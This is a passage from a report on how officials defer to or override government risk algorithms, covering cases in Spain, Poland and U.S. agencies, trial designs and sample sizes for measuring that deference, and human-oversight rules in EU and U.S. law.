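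The system's failures do not measure how much officers defer to it either. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. The scores badly underestimated the danger to these women, but this shows that officers failed to correct a score only if they had reason to think the danger was greater.

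More overrides would not necessarily have protected more women. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 ruling in which a Spanish court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and the officers changed the rating to the lowest level without further inquiries.

### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

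From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Caseworkers could change the profile but had to justify doing so. Early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they changed just under 1% of profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share at under 4%.

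Caseworkers would have agreed with the computer in some cases without seeing its answer. The questionnaire put 65% of people in the middle profile, according to the German research institute HIIG, so a caseworker who chose that profile for everyone would have matched the computer 65% of the time. But even if caseworkers alone would have agreed in 90% of cases, a final rate of 99% means that they gave way in nine out of ten disagreements. They had reasons to give way, as AlgorithmWatch reports that staff lacked time to consider the results in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

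Yet caseworkers influenced more profiles than they openly overrode. They entered 16 of the 24 answers themselves after an interview, and some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, call these practices "invisible". The official record would count such a case as agreement, even though the caseworker had in effect overruled the computer. AlgorithmWatch also found that the computer's result was final in many areas but only part of a longer assessment in others. Because caseworkers openly overrode so few profiles, much of that variation probably came from how they filled in the answers.

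The Polish figures can't show whether caseworkers trusted the tool too much, because the ministry did not design it to predict who would find work. The ministry adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. Caseworkers had no fact about a person that could prove a profile wrong, so the figures don't test automation bias in Skitka's sense.

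### Ways to test the forecast

After launch, the agency needs to know what officials would have done without the score. Randomly hiding the score in some cases is the most direct way to find out.

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised display | Cases with the score visible and hidden | Officials may apply lessons from the score to cases without it |
| Cut-off | Cases just above and below the line for a label or recommendation | Describes only cases near the line, and staff may adjust answers to cross it |
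| Staggered launch | Offices with the tool and offices still waiting for it | Needs many offices, and other reforms may arrive at the same time |
| Planted errors | Decisions made with correct and deliberately wrong scores | Could harm people if used in real cases |

A staggered launch suits a tool that changes how a whole office works, especially if the agency assigns the launch dates at random. Comparing cases just above and below a cut-off score needs no planning, but, as in Virginia, you cannot tell from a jump at the cut-off whether the overall rate has changed.

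Planting errors is the only method designed to test whether officials notice bad advice. A court can't ethically tell a magistrate that a harmless person is dangerous, because the person may spend the night in jail before anyone corrects the score. Safer options are to plant errors in closed files during training, or to study accidental errors, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny County. But officials may be more careful in an exercise than at the end of a long shift, and an agency that discovers an accidental error has to fix it at once.

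A third option is to choose at random between the scores of two equally accurate models, as Lee and colleagues did in university admissions. This shows how much officials' decisions depend on the score they see, without deliberately introducing errors.

Whatever design it uses, an agency could keep hiding the score in a small random share of cases for several years. Otherwise it can't separate the effects of growing trust in the tool from those of staff turnover.

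### How many cases a trial needs

For a trial that randomises individual cases, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of restriction without the score and p₂ is the rate with it. The figure 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 30% to 27%, an agency would need about 3,600 cases in each group. Detecting a change half as large would take about four times as many.

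Alder County would need even more cases, about 6,700 per group or more than three years of hearings, to detect its forecast fall in cash bail from 45% to 42.6%. It could get a result sooner by comparing how often judges agree with the recommendation in each group. The forecast implies 65% agreement when the recommendation is hidden and 69% when it is visible, a difference that takes about 2,200 cases per group, or just over a year, to detect. This difference is easier to detect because every decision that changes to match the recommendation raises the agreement rate, while changes toward and away from cash bail offset each other in the cash bail rate. The agreement rate is therefore a good outcome for a trial, even though it is misleading on its own.

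A trial that randomises whole offices needs more cases, because decisions made in the same office tend to be alike. The number of cases from the formula rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per office and ρ measures how similar decisions within an office are. With 200 cases per office and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs nearly 18,000 cases instead of 3,600.

### Human review as a legal safeguard

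Many laws let governments use algorithms only if a person makes or reviews the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green, who ran the experiments with Chen described earlier, argues that such review often fails because people are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The promise of review then makes a flawed tool seem safe and lets its makers blame front-line staff for its mistakes. Green would instead require agencies to publish evidence that a tool improves their officials' decisions, and to get public approval before using it.

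Officials do override algorithms in practice. Allegheny's call workers caught many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and when Utah's judges disagreed with lenient advice, they kept to their own view about nine times out of ten. Green argues that judges' overrides usually make things worse. That was true of most judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, but the Dane County judge did better than the tool.

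After the launch in Alder County, magistrates would still disagree with the tool in about 31 of every hundred cases, down from 35, so they would not be rubber-stamping its recommendations. If they are right in 60% of those 31 cases, their overrides correct about 19 of the tool's decisions and spoil about 12. If they are right in only 40%, they correct about 12 and spoil about 19, and the county would make fewer mistakes by letting the tool decide. A low switching rate is therefore evidence that magistrates judge independently, but justifying a law that relies on their review also requires evidence about how accurate their overrides are.

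Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since training about automation bias prevented only about a third of the commission errors in Skitka's experiment.

These rules do not yet apply. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated October 2026). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include many in policing, courts and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

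The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a stricter approach, in which agencies treat a system as if it were deciding alone when officials rely heavily on its advice. An agency would need to know its switching rate to apply this recommendation properly. One of the paper's examples is a risk tool in Durham, England, whose recommendations police officers "frequently followed", which could mean that they deferred to the tool or that they usually agreed with it.

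In the United States, the human reviewer's role helps determine whether federal safeguards apply. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies that use high-impact AI must assess its effects, train staff and let people appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

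The memorandum presumes that several of the Department of Homeland Security's tools are high-impact, but the department disagrees on the grounds that it does not fully rely on their output. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that people can't unsee an output, so it necessarily influences what they do next. This is too strong as a general claim, since Pennsylvania's judges could not remember their sentencing tool ever affecting a decision. But the department's argument is no better supported, because having a reviewer does not show that the reviewer's decisions are independent of the output. For tools that give advice about individual people, the department could test this by hiding the output in a random sample of cases where this is safe.

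Even with a good estimate, people could still disagree about what "a principal basis" means. Alder County's recommendation would change the outcome in only four cases out of a hundred, which hardly sounds like a principal basis for the court's decisions, but it would be the deciding factor for the 160 people a year in those cases.

Some of the department's tools also determine which cases a human will see. Its surveillance towers on the border alert agents when they detect someone. The department argues that the AI "merely alerts", but Froude points out that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Human review can correct commission errors in such a system, because an agent who responds to a false alert can see that nobody is there, but omission errors go uncorrected because no one checks the places where the tower raised no alert.
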